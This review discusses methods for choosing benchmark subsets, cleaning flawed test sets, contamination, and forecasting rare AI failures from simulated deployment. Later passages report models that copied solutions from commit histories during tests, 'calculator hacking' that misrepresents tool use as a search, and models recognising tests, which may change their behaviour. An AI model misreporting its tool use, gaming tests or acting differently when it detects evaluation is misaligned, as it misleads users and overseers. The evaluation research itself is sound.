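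The genetic search in the last column is Wang and colleagues' own method, EssenceBench. Its first step resembles the removal of near copies from web text. It goes through the items in order and drops any that are too similar to an earlier item in wording, or too closely correlated with one in results across models. For example, two mathematics problems describe the same three lockers, with the known and unknown sizes swapped. Two others, one about silver and gold pesos and one about the marks on a history test, look quite different, but models do similarly on both. In a separate experiment on GSM8K, this step lowered the error most when the final subset was small.

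The search starts with many random subsets of the required size. It scores each subset by how well a curve fitted to its results predicts a group of models' scores on the full test. It then picks pairs of good subsets as parents, combines random items from both into a new subset, makes a few random changes, and adjusts the new subset to the required size. The best subsets survive into the next generation. After many generations, another fitted model estimates how much each item contributed to the best subsets. The search then repeats within three smaller pools: the items with the highest contributions, the items with the lowest, and a random selection. It continues with whichever pool gives the lowest error.

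This search uses the score matrix, so it has far more information than perplexity or GraNd, which need only the items and one language model. It is fairer to compare those two scores with the random sample. The search may also have had an advantage in the final test. Wang and colleagues set aside 10% of the models for testing, but they don't specify whether these were separate from the models used to score candidate subsets during the search. If they were the same, the errors in the last column are too low.

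The conference paper's main claim about rankings also needs correcting. According to its abstract, 50 HellaSwag items are enough to place 95% of models within 5% of their true rank, meaning that a model's predicted place is off by at most 5% of the number of models. In the detailed results, 50 items place only 74% of models that close, and 95% within 10%. Placing 95% of models within 5% took 150 items.

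The comparison with training scores has weaknesses too. The gradients, taken on the final token, came from a single, fully trained model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, although Paul and colleagues designed GraNd for early training. Wang and colleagues don't specify whether they kept the items with high or low perplexity. At 50 items, the two scores' errors match to four decimal places on both ARC and WinoGrande, which looks like a copying mistake. The paper describes ARC as having 400 items but reports subsets of 450 and 500. It lists 44,000 items for WinoGrande, although all six leaderboard benchmarks together have about 29,000. The MMLU result probably holds despite these problems, since both scores trailed the random sample by more than four points at every size, but the smaller differences deserve little weight.

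### Scoring items one at a time or choosing them together

A training score may fail on test items because it was made for training, or because of how the evaluator used it to select items. GraNd selection, for example, is top-k selection, which takes the highest-scoring items and ignores how they overlap. Yao and colleagues' experiment helps to separate the two explanations because it includes top-k methods from testing and joint methods from training.

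Their own method, facility location, takes its name from the problem of placing warehouses near customers. For a set of items V and a subset A, it measures

$$f(A) = \sum_{i \in V} \max_{j \in A} w_{ij}$$

where w_ij is the similarity of items i and j. Each item in the full set looks for its most similar item in the subset, and f adds up those similarities. Yao and colleagues compute the similarity from text alone. They join each prompt to its answer key or grading rule, turn the result into an embedding, and take the cosine between two embeddings, with negative values set to zero.

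Suppose a benchmark has five items. Items 1, 2 and 3 are alike, with similarities of 0.9 between 1 and 2, 0.8 between 1 and 3, and 0.7 between 2 and 3. Items 4 and 5 have a similarity of 0.6, and every other pair has 0.1. Item 1 alone gives f = 1 + 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 2.9, item 2 gives 2.8, item 3 gives 2.7, and items 4 and 5 give 1.9 each. An evaluator who scores items separately and keeps the best two picks items 1 and 2, for which f is 3.0. Items 1 and 4 give 4.3, because item 4 also represents item 5.

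Trying every subset of a large benchmark is infeasible, so Yao and colleagues use a greedy algorithm. It starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the item that raises f the most. In the example, it takes item 1 first, after which item 2 would add only 0.1 and item 4 would add 1.4. An item never adds more to a set than it would have added to a part of that set. For functions with this property, called submodularity, the greedy result is always at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible f. The guarantee covers f, which measures similarity of text, and doesn't limit the error in the models' scores.

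If all similarities are kept, the first few items chosen are already somewhat similar to almost everything, and later choices add hardly anything. Yao and colleagues therefore keep only the largest similarities for each item. They tune the number kept on the results of 12 models, so the method needs some past scores, though far fewer than methods built on a score matrix. They also set the similarity between items from different benchmarks to zero, so that an item can represent only others from its own benchmark.

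They tested the subsets on the six remaining models, and repeated this until each of the 18 models had been held out once. They measured the relative error of each capability score. An error of 0.14 means a model with a true score of 50% in mathematics would typically get an estimate seven points off. In the table, k-center and clustering use the same text embeddings as facility location.

| Method | How it chooses | Error with 80 items | Error with 200 items |
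|---|---|---|---|
| Hardest items | Top-k by difficulty | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Discrimination | Top-k by correlation with the models' overall scores | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| k-center | Jointly, so that no item is far from a chosen one | 0.29 | 0.15 |
| Clustering | Jointly, taking the item nearest each cluster's centre | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Random sample | By chance | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Facility location | Jointly, so that the chosen items resemble the full set | 0.14 | 0.11 |

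The two worst methods come from test theory, so a method made for testing can fail badly at choosing test items. The failure of GraNd and perplexity on MMLU may therefore have little to do with their origin. Yao and colleagues say their top-k methods did poorly because the highest-scoring items tended to come from a single benchmark.

That failure comes partly from how they predict scores. They take the plain average of a model's results on the chosen items from each benchmark, whereas a fitted curve like the one Wang and colleagues used would correct some of the bias towards hard items. Discrimination is also useful when the evaluator uses it to choose items as a set, as metabench does by spreading its choices over bands of ability.

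The random sample may be a weak baseline. The six mathematics benchmarks contribute 1,652 of the 61,498 items, while MMLU and MMLU-Pro contribute 26,074. If the sample came from all items pooled together, the mathematics score would rest on about two of the 80 items, on average. Facility location had the advantage of treating each benchmark separately. Yao and colleagues removed that restriction in another run, and the method still did better than random selection at every subset size they tried. They don't report a random sample that takes a fixed number of items from each benchmark, which would be the natural baseline for an evaluator without past results. Results also varied considerably between the three groups of test models, with standard errors at 80 items of 0.03 for facility location and 0.02 for random selection.

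### Coverage and diversity

Selecting items jointly doesn't by itself guarantee a good subset. The k-center method, an established way to choose training examples for coverage, did worse than a random sample at 80 items. With embeddings learned from the models' results instead of text, it only tied with the random sample, but it did better at 200 items.

This is probably because the k-center objective depends only on the worst-covered item. Its greedy version always adds the item farthest from everything chosen so far. Suppose 100 ordinary items each have a similarity of 0.5 to their nearest chosen item, and one very odd item has a similarity of 0.1. Greedy k-center adds the odd item next. Greedy facility location instead adds the item with the largest total gain in similarity. Adding a typical ordinary item might raise all 100 similarities from 0.5 to 0.8, a gain of 30, while adding the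 odd one gains 0.9. k-center can therefore use much of a small budget on odd items that add little to the full score.

Methods that aim for diversity had the same problem. Yao and colleagues tried six versions of the determinantal point process, a technique that favours sets of items whose embeddings differ as much as possible. With 80 items, all six had larger capability errors than the random sample, and several drew heavily on one benchmark. A varied set overrepresents rare examples, which may have helped Lee and colleagues' models but distorts a plain average.

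The selection rule matters, and so does the representation, meaning the numbers that describe each item. When Yao and colleagues ran facility location on embeddings learned from the models' results, the error of the overall score at 80 items was 0.141, compared with 0.050 for text embeddings. They had only 18 models to learn from. To see how stable the learned embeddings were, they compared the item similarities obtained from different groups of models. The rank correlation was only 0.30 on one tool-use benchmark and 0.92 on the most stable benchmarks. Text embeddings don't depend on which models are available.

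*Disentangling the Roles of Representation and Selection in Data Pruning* (Du, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied how training examples are represented separately from which algorithm selects them. Better representations, such as training gradients, generally led to better selections whichever algorithm was used. No algorithm was best everywhere, and algorithms with the same stated aim could select very different examples. An evaluator who borrows a "diverse" or "representative" method from training research should therefore check which examples it selects.

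Top-k selection also fails in training when the developer keeps very little data. *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* (Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues, 2025) collects results for an image classifier trained on 1% of CIFAR-10 (500 images). Accuracy was 26.7% with GraNd, 31.1% with k-center, 36.7% with a random sample and 38.9% with facility location. The last three ranked in the same order in Yao and colleagues' test with 80 items, although that experiment estimated scores rather than training a network. Moser and colleagues observe that methods that do well when little data is kept tend to lose their lead at around 10% of the dataset.

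This may partly explain why top-k selection works for web text. Test subsets are tiny, such as Yao and colleagues' 80 items (0.13% of their pool) or 500 items from MMLU (about 3%). But a web filter that keeps a tenth of a 300-billion-token pool leaves tens of millions of pages, which will usually include many kinds of text even though the filter doesn't check for variety.

Researchers have used facility location for both jobs. They used methods of this family to choose speech recordings for training as early as 2009. CRAIG, a later training method, uses facility location to find a small set of examples whose combined gradient approximates that of the full dataset, and weights each chosen example by how many others lie closest to it. Anchor Points weights its test items in the same way, by cluster size. In both cases the weight lets one example represent the ones left out, so a developer who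 wants the subset to imitate the full dataset has much the same problem as an evaluator.

Yao and colleagues also applied facility location to whole benchmarks. Using past scores of more than 5,000 models on MMLU, they chose a few of its 57 subjects and predicted new models' scores on the rest. One subject chosen this way explained 86% of the variation in those scores, compared with 77% for a random one. With five subjects, the figures were 92% and 89%. The advantage was again largest for the smallest selection.

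### Choosing training text by how well it ranks models

Item discrimination did badly as a top-k rule for choosing test items, but a close counterpart works for choosing training text. *Predictive Data Selection* (Shum, Huang and colleagues, 2025) starts from earlier evidence that a model's loss on certain kinds of raw text predicts its benchmark scores. It proposes that text whose losses rank models correctly also teaches models well. The method is called PreSelect.

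For a document d, they compute the loss per character of N existing models. They number the models from the lowest benchmark score to the highest, write C₁ to C_N for the losses, and define the document's predictive strength as

$$S(d) = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i < j} \mathbb{1}\{C_i > C_j\}$$

The indicator equals 1 when the weaker model of a pair has the higher loss, so S is the share of pairs that the document puts in the right order. Without ties, S equals (1 + τ)/2, where τ is the Kendall's tau that evaluators use to judge test subsets. Six models form 15 pairs, so a document that gets 12 of them right has a predictive strength of 0.8.

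Shum and colleagues ranked six Llama models with 7 to 65 billion parameters by their average score on 12 benchmarks. They took 300 pages from each of the 3,000 most common websites in their corpus, 900,000 in all, and computed every model's loss on each page. They then trained a fastText classifier, using about 200,000 pages with the highest predictive strength as positive examples and about 200,000 with the lowest as negative examples. They scored the rest of the corpus with the classifier and kept the top 10%. The method needs no training runs of large models, unlike approaches that estimate each example's influence on a trained model.

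The table shows results for models with one billion parameters. Accuracy is the average over seven tasks. The last column gives the bits per character a model needs to encode mathematical text, and a lower number means better prediction.

| Training text | Tokens | Average accuracy | Bits per character, mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 30 billion | 28.1% | 1.02 |
| Lowest perplexity | 30 billion | 29.1% | 0.96 |
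| FineWeb-Edu classifier | 30 billion | 31.1% | 0.91 |
| DCLM classifier | 30 billion | 31.2% | 0.86 |
| PreSelect | 30 billion | 33.4% | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 300 billion | 31.3% | 0.89 |

Training on 30 billion tokens chosen by PreSelect gave better results than training on 300 billion unselected tokens. Three-billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens scored 39.5% with PreSelect, 37.8% with the DCLM classifier and 34.7% with random text. On a different corpus, C4, one-billion-parameter models scored 46.8% with PreSelect, 45.2% with Engstrom and colleagues' method and 44.7% with random text. The seven-task average somewhat overstates PreSelect's advantage, since its lead over random text at one billion parameters fell from 5.3 points to 3.1 when measured on 15 tasks. Accuracy on MMLU stayed close to 25%, the score expected from guessing, for every method and model size.

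PreSelect may work for a simpler reason than its developers suggest. The six models it uses rank on benchmarks by size, with Llama 2 ahead of Llama 1 when sizes are equal. A document with high predictive strength is therefore, almost by construction, one that larger models predict better than smaller ones. Selecting such documents would exclude text that is equally easy for every model, such as boilerplate, and text that is equally hard for all of them, such as random strings. Shum and colleagues first tried models from several families, but the selected text was no better than a random sample. They attribute this to noise in the benchmark scores, since models from different families respond differently to the same prompt. The simpler explanation also fits this result, because the ranking of models from different families depends less on size.

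Choosing whole websites in this way worked poorly. An earlier method that ranked sites by the correlation between losses and benchmark scores reached 28.6%, barely above random text. It filled its budget with about 1,500 sites and discarded the rest, including some good ones such as Wikipedia. PreSelect scores single pages and raised Wikipedia's share of the text from 0.36% to 3.12%. However, the words that count most strongly against a page include "COVID-19" and "coronavirus", along with more predictable ones such as "Register" and "Shipping". A developer who wants a model to know about the pandemic would have to correct for that.

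Using benchmark scores to choose training text may also fit the training data to the benchmarks. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) distinguishes two ways this can inflate a score. In benchmaxxing, a developer optimises towards a benchmark, for instance by imitating its questions or answer format, without training on the test items, whereas in benchleaking the items enter the training data. A typical sign of benchmaxxing is a high score that doesn't carry over to reworded or new questions.

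PreSelect seems to be a mild case of benchmaxxing at most. The benchmarks affect the choice of training text only through their ranking of six models, and almost any broad set of tests would rank a 65-billion-parameter model above a 7-billion-parameter one. The gains on raw mathematical and program text are further evidence for this, because they don't involve benchmark questions. The risk would be greater with many source models and one narrow benchmark, since the ranking would then reflect more of that benchmark's quirks. Mizrahi and colleagues used benchmarks more directly, selecting pages that resembled benchmark questions, and their models lost some broader ability.

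### Web quality classifiers applied to test items

In *Gaperon*, Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) ran web quality classifiers on benchmark items to learn how filtering affects test questions posted on the web, not to choose among the items. The DCLM classifier ranked every MMLU and GSM8K item they examined in the top 5% of documents. If a developer keeps only the top 5% of pages, all of these items survive and their share of the training data becomes 20 times as large. The FineWeb-Edu classifier also ranked test items highly.

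Shum and colleagues found that "Question:", "Answer:", "Why" and "Given" are among the words that most raise a page's score from the DCLM classifier. The classifier was trained on instructions paired with answers, so it gives higher scores to text in the form most benchmarks use.

Godey and colleagues built a different classifier for their own French and English models. They trained it on a language model's ratings of accuracy, clarity, grammar and general usefulness, and it did not rank test items unusually high. Their models scored lower on benchmarks than comparable ones, although a language model acting as judge rated their text higher. When they continued training one version on a mixture that deliberately included test sets, its scores became competitive. Some of the benchmark gain from a popular filter may therefore come from leaked questions, and comparing filters can't show how much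 unless someone checks the training text for test items. The same check would be useful for PreSelect, which Shum and colleagues compared with the DCLM classifier on public benchmarks.

No published study seems to have used a web quality classifier to pick a test subset. The DCLM classifier would be a poor candidate, because a score that puts every item in the top 5% mostly reflects their question-and-answer format. An evaluator could instead train a classifier to recognise the benchmark's own items and keep those it rates highest, but these wouldn't reliably be the most typical. When Nait Saada and colleagues trained classifiers on the data they wanted to imitate, the highest-rated web pages were not always the closest to the target benchmark. One classifier had learned to rate pages by length because its reference texts were short.

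## When should a test set be cleaned, and what should it represent?

Dropping untidy items from a test changes what the test measures. Cleaning should therefore fix errors in the measurement, such as wrong answer keys or broken grading programs, but keep flaws that are part of the task. Spelling mistakes in users' questions, for example, should stay because models will get such questions in use.

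### Wrong answer keys

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets of images, text and audio. They used a model to predict every label and flagged the items where its prediction differed most strongly from the given label. Five paid workers then checked each flagged item, or a sample of the flagged items in the two largest datasets. About half of the flagged items were mislabelled, meaning that fewer than three workers agreed with the given label. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong, and in ImageNet 5.8% were.

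Correcting the labels did not change the order of the models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But larger models matched the wrong labels more often than smaller ones, and were less accurate on the same images once the labels were corrected. Northcutt and colleagues calculated that ResNet-18, a small image classifier, would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled images rose by 6%. Wrong labels can therefore change a ranking when models differ in how often they match them. In the invented example below, 50 of a test's 1,000 items have wrong labels.

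| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers on the 950 sound items | 900 | 890 |
| Answers that match the wrong key on the other 50 | 2 | 20 |
| Answers to those 50 that are really right | 45 | 25 |
| Score with the original keys | 90.2% | 91.0% |
| Score after deleting the 50 items | 94.7% | 93.7% |
| Score after repairing the 50 keys | 94.5% | 91.5% |

Either deleting or repairing the items puts the better model first again, but repairing them also recovers the evidence that A is much better on those 50. Deletion is the right choice only when a question has no definite answer.

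Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, gave samples from fifteen older benchmarks to several leading models and inspected by hand every question that at least one model missed. They corrected wrong keys and removed questions that were ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete. One GSM8K problem, for example, starts with ten cattle stalls and later has twenty. Of 300 GSM8K questions, they removed 26 and corrected the key of one. The average model's errors fell from 10.1 to 5.2 on this sample and from 18.8 to 4.3 on SVAMP, another set of school mathematics problems.

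The remaining errors were real. When asked how many buses a school trip needs, one version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes added an extra bus even though the division came out even. It did this 20% of the time on similar problems whose answer was a prime number.

Deleting questions also changes the make-up of a test. Vendrow and colleagues removed 193 of 750 reading questions, many of which had more acceptable answers than anyone could list, but only 9 of 600 logic questions, which a program had generated. If the questions had been pooled into one test, reading would have gone from the larger group to the smaller one. The researchers kept each category's weight fixed by scoring the categories separately and averaging the scores. *AI-Enabled Quality Assurance for Multiple-Choice Assessment Items* (2026) reports an audit of twelve multiple-choice benchmarks in which filtering out badly written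 items changed the ranking of models more than random filtering did. However, the remaining items may also differ from the removed ones in content and difficulty, so better writing may not be the cause.

Repairs can also introduce errors. Vendrow and colleagues' work agreed with an earlier expert revision of MMLU on 99 of 100 shared questions. On the remaining question, an expert had accidentally replaced a correct answer with a wrong one. Automatic repair has done much worse. In the multiple-choice audit, language models rewrote flawed TruthfulQA items, and the share with at least two detected flaws fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%. But the checking program found new flaws in 56% to 68% of the rewritten items.

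### Broken graders and one-sided audits

A program often grades the answers, and its mistakes can affect scores more than the models' mistakes do. In an example from *Auditing the Audit* (2026), a program had to extract a model's answers from free text. It succeeded on only 44% of TruthfulQA items and marked the rest wrong, so the model could not have scored above 44%. In the same work, one version of the test also listed the correct options first, so a model with a slight preference for the first option could get a perfect score.

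The largest recent corrections come from physics. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 152 cases from three benchmarks built from public sources and found the benchmark or its grader at fault in 148. Removing flawed questions and repairing the grading raised average scores by 46 points, to between 85% and 95%. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 scored 47.3% and 47.0% before the corrections and 78.7% and 75.7% after them, so the faulty test had hidden a three-point gap.

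Programming tests have similar problems. In SWE-bench, a model has to fix a reported bug in a real open-source project, and the grader runs the project's own software tests. In 2024, OpenAI had engineers review 1,699 of the tasks and published the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, in which at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 tasks. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that the task never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description left out.

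The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 often failed. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, and nobody audited the 362 tasks outside that group in this round. An audit of failures can find tests that reject correct solutions, but it misses tests that accept incorrect ones, because those tasks are recorded as passes. Corrections found this way therefore nearly always raise scores.

Such an audit can also favour the model whose failures it starts from. Suppose 40 tasks are broken, and model A happens to pass ten of them and model B a different ten. An evaluator who inspects only A's failures finds 30 broken tasks and deletes them, including the ten that B passed. The ten broken tasks left in the test set are the ones A passed and B failed. To avoid this, an evaluator can inspect every item that any of the models missed, as Vendrow and colleagues did, and add a random sample of items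 that all of them passed. Vendrow and colleagues did not add such a sample, and they say their error counts are lower bounds because all the models might give the same wrong answer as the key.

OpenAI's next audit also looked for tests that were too weak. OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 public tasks, as a replacement, but it withdrew that advice in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the models' attempts and the tests, and flagged 286 tasks. Five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34% of the benchmark. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 broken tasks, and OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken overall. Weak tests that let incomplete fixes pass were the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark according to the engineers, but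 only 4.1% according to the agents.

Other audits have found both kinds of error. *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark* (2026) cites a project that wrote more tests for SWE-bench and exposed wrong fixes that the original tests had accepted. It also cites an audit of benchmarks for writing database queries, in which correcting the questions and reference answers changed the ranking of methods.

### Repeated items

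If a test contains the same question twice, that question counts double, and the test seems more precise than it is. Suppose a 100-item test consists of 50 questions, each appearing twice. For a model that solves 70% of such questions, the usual formula gives a standard error of 4.6 points, but the true value is about 6.5. An evaluator can fix this by running each question once. If the repetition is deliberate, perhaps because users ask one question twice as often, the evaluator can still run it once and give the result double weight.

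Similar questions are a harder case. In *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an evaluator treats them as duplicates. They embedded each item and linked any two items whose embeddings were closer than a threshold. They then searched for a maximum independent set, the largest set of items in which no two are linked. A looser threshold links more pairs and leaves a smaller set.

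They tried 2,558 combinations of settings on four benchmarks, using existing results for 66 models, and compared each resulting ranking with the full benchmark's ranking by Spearman's rho. Mild pruning removed 64% to 82% of the items and gave an average rho of 0.97 to 0.98. With heavy pruning, rho fell to between 0.67 and 0.81. Agreement was weaker at the top of the ranking, where the subset and the full benchmark typically shared about four of their five best models with the mildest pruning and only about two with the heaviest.

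Agreement with the full ranking stays high after mild pruning because of how many items remain, and the choice of items doesn't help. Random subsets of the same size agreed with the full ranking slightly better on average. With the recommended settings, random subsets were also closer to the full scores on all four benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, the average error was 1.7 points for random subsets and 3.6 for the pruned subset.

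Kjorvezir and colleagues pruned 1,000 MMLU-Pro items to 281, which made the scores less accurate because it changed the weight of each topic.

| Topic | Share of the full set | Share after pruning |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 12.5% | 6.4% |
| Physics | 11.8% | 6.4% |
| Biology | 5.9% | 11.7% |
| Health | 5.6% | 9.6% |

About one in seven mathematics items remained after pruning, compared with more than half of the biology items. Such uneven pruning can reverse a close comparison between models. If model A leads by ten points in mathematics and physics, model B leads by ten in biology and health, and they tie on everything else, A is 1.3 points ahead overall on the full set, but B is 0.9 points ahead on the pruned set.

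The removed items were not really duplicates either. Kjorvezir and colleagues paired each removed item with the most similar one they had kept, and measured the share of models that got both right or both wrong. On MMLU-Pro the share was 64.2%, compared with 64.0% for pairs matched only in topic and difficulty. The other two benchmarks with topic labels gave similar results. Two questions about the same theorem can have similar embeddings and still test different things. An evaluator can safely remove exact copies and simple rewordings, but should remove items that are merely similar only to deliberately balance the topics.

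### Items that models have already seen

Contamination, the presence of test items or close copies in a model's training data, lets a model answer from memory. Suppose a model has seen 20% of a test's items and solves 95% of those, but only 60% of the others. It scores 67%, higher than an uncontaminated model that solves 65% of the test.

OpenAI found evidence that every model it examined had seen some of SWE-bench Verified during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the engineers had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about every task for up to 15 turns, trying to draw out details they could know only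 from training. Each model reproduced the original fix or exact details of the task for at least some tasks. The probe doesn't measure how many points the models gained from having seen this material. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

Contamination can also hide other faults in a test set from an audit. A model that has memorized what a badly designed test requires will pass it, so an evaluator who inspects only failures will not examine that test.

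An evaluator can remove contaminated items, but has to remove them for every model in the comparison, because models are trained on different data. The remaining items may also differ from the removed ones, since widely discussed questions are the most likely to leak. Replacing the items with new, unpublished ones avoids both problems but takes more work.

Developers can also remove test material from the training data. They usually search the training corpus for runs of consecutive words from the test items and delete the matching pages or passages. Benchmark builders can put a canary string, a unique piece of text that marks test material, in their files so that developers can find and drop those files. OpenAI recommends both strict use of canary strings and password protection for published tests. Developers delete matching pages regardless of quality, so some may be excellent training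 text. Godey and colleagues found that a popular quality classifier ranks test questions among the highest-quality text on the web.

Neither method would have caught the edit_only leak, because release notes contain no canary string and share few word sequences with the benchmark's task descriptions. To prevent it by filtering, a developer would have had to drop much of the projects' public history, which is useful text for learning to program. For tests built from public material, it is easier to choose events that happened after the models' training data ended.

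Purging the training data also doesn't help if a model can look up the answer during the test. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-Bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes. The evaluator has to repair the test environment instead.

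### Harmful prompts

Some developers remove toxic pages from training text, but a safety test needs toxic and dangerous requests. A refusal rate, for example, is the share of harmful requests that a model declines, so it can't be calculated without them. Running the usual safety filters over a test set would delete these requests.

Harmful requests are rare in ordinary use, so a random sample contains too few of them. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 includes a harmful request, and the model complies with 5% of such requests. A random sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about ten harmful requests and probably no failures. A test of 1,000 harmful requests would produce about 50 failures. If the requests in the test resemble the ones users send, the evaluator can multiply 5% by one in 10,000 to estimate that the model will fail in about one conversation in 200,000.

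That condition often fails, because evaluators tend to collect the hardest cases they can find. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.4 Thinking includes challenging prompts built around cases that earlier OpenAI models had handled badly, and OpenAI states that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Such a set can show whether a model has improved on a known weakness, but not how often users will run into that weakness.

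### Representing the full benchmark

A subset that reproduces the full benchmark's scores or rankings also reproduces its flaws, so evaluators should clean the benchmark before choosing the subset. A random sample of 100 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro would contain about 30 broken ones. A subset that matched the uncorrected physics scores to within a point would still have missed the corrected scores by about 46 points on average. If the source models' answers were saved, the evaluator can regrade them with the repaired keys and update the score matrix without running the models again. If the tasks have changed, the models have to answer them again.

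A model's rank on a clean benchmark may still be a poor guide to its rank on other benchmarks. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) ranked 61 models on 24 benchmarks. The average Kendall's tau between two benchmarks was 0.52, which means they typically ordered nearly a quarter of the model pairs differently. This was partly because some models had trained on material closer to a given test. When every model first received the same additional training for each benchmark, the average tau rose to 0.76. So a subset can reproduce one benchmark's results perfectly and still be a poor predictor of how models rank on another.

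### Representing real use

A test set can instead represent what people ask. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of user messages from recent ChatGPT conversations, keeps each conversation up to that message, and has the unreleased model write the next reply. A grading model then checks every reply for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or lying about the use of a tool. The share of bad replies is the forecast of how often the released model will misbehave. After release, the same grading model checks real conversations, so OpenAI can compare the forecast with the actual rate.

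The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their main forecasts before looking at the results. They first tested whether the simulation could predict if a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. Among kinds whose frequency changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it was right 84% of the time. On the categories that the challenging prompts also cover, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for those prompts, which were selected for difficulty and did barely better than chance.

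Forecasting exact rates was harder. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no more accurate overall than assuming that rates would stay the same as the previous model's, although it was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially. Its largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues traced most of the large errors to differences between the simulation and the real system, such as how tools behaved. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

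Real conversations also make it harder for a model to recognise a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of transcripts from conventional tests as tests, often because of their format, such as exam-style questions, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. Rewriting test items into a neat, uniform format could therefore make a safety test less accurate, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

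This sample represents real use imperfectly. Williams and colleagues left out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data. They also sampled individual messages, so a conversation with 40 user messages was 40 times as likely to contribute as one with a single message. Another evaluator might prefer to count each conversation or each person equally. The messages also came from users of the previous model, who may ask a more capable one for different things.

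Outside researchers have no access to such logs. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. They had recent OpenAI models write a new final reply to about 100,000 of them. In the main study's comparison, forecasts from WildChat were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat errors were about 37 times as large for misbehaviour linked to tools and long tasks as for other categories. About two thirds of the sampled conversations have at most two user messages, and 3% consist only of a greeting. WildChat may well represent its own users, but few of them asked a model to work on its own for an hour.

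### Representing rare failures

Sampling real use doesn't work for very rare failures. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure at least once, an evaluator needs about 3/r random conversations, where r is the failure's frequency. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, that means 30 million. A sample of one million would miss it about nine times out of ten. OpenAI puts the practical limit of its simulation at about one in 200,000 messages and still uses targeted tests for rare, severe risks.

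Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk of rare failures from small samples. A model's replies vary between attempts, so a prompt that produced a safe reply may still have a small chance of producing a dangerous one. The researchers call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, p. An evaluator can estimate p by sampling many replies, or calculate it directly from the model's probabilities if the target is one specific sentence. These estimates show which prompts came closest to failing, even if the test produced no failures.

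The forecast extrapolates from those prompts. Jones and colleagues convert each probability into a score:

$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the statistics of records and rare extremes, suggests that the highest scores should rise along a straight line as the number of prompts grows tenfold, a hundredfold and so on. If ψ(n) is the score that one prompt in n exceeds, then

$$\ln\frac{1}{n} = a\,\psi(n) + b$$

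They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger n.

Suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has an elicitation probability above 0.01%, and one in 1,000 has a probability above 0.1%. As n rises tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, −ln p falls by a quarter, from 9.21 to 6.91. On the straight line, it falls by another quarter with each tenfold increase in n, to 5.18 and then 3.89. The forecast is that one prompt in 100,000 will have an elicitation probability of about 2%.

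Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They had a model write 100,000 requests for each substance, made forecasts from small samples, and compared the forecasts with results from larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, the method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

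Many small probabilities can also add up. The chance that at least one of n prompts produces the behaviour is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

For a million prompts with a probability of one in a million each, this comes to 63%, although no single prompt is noticeably dangerous.

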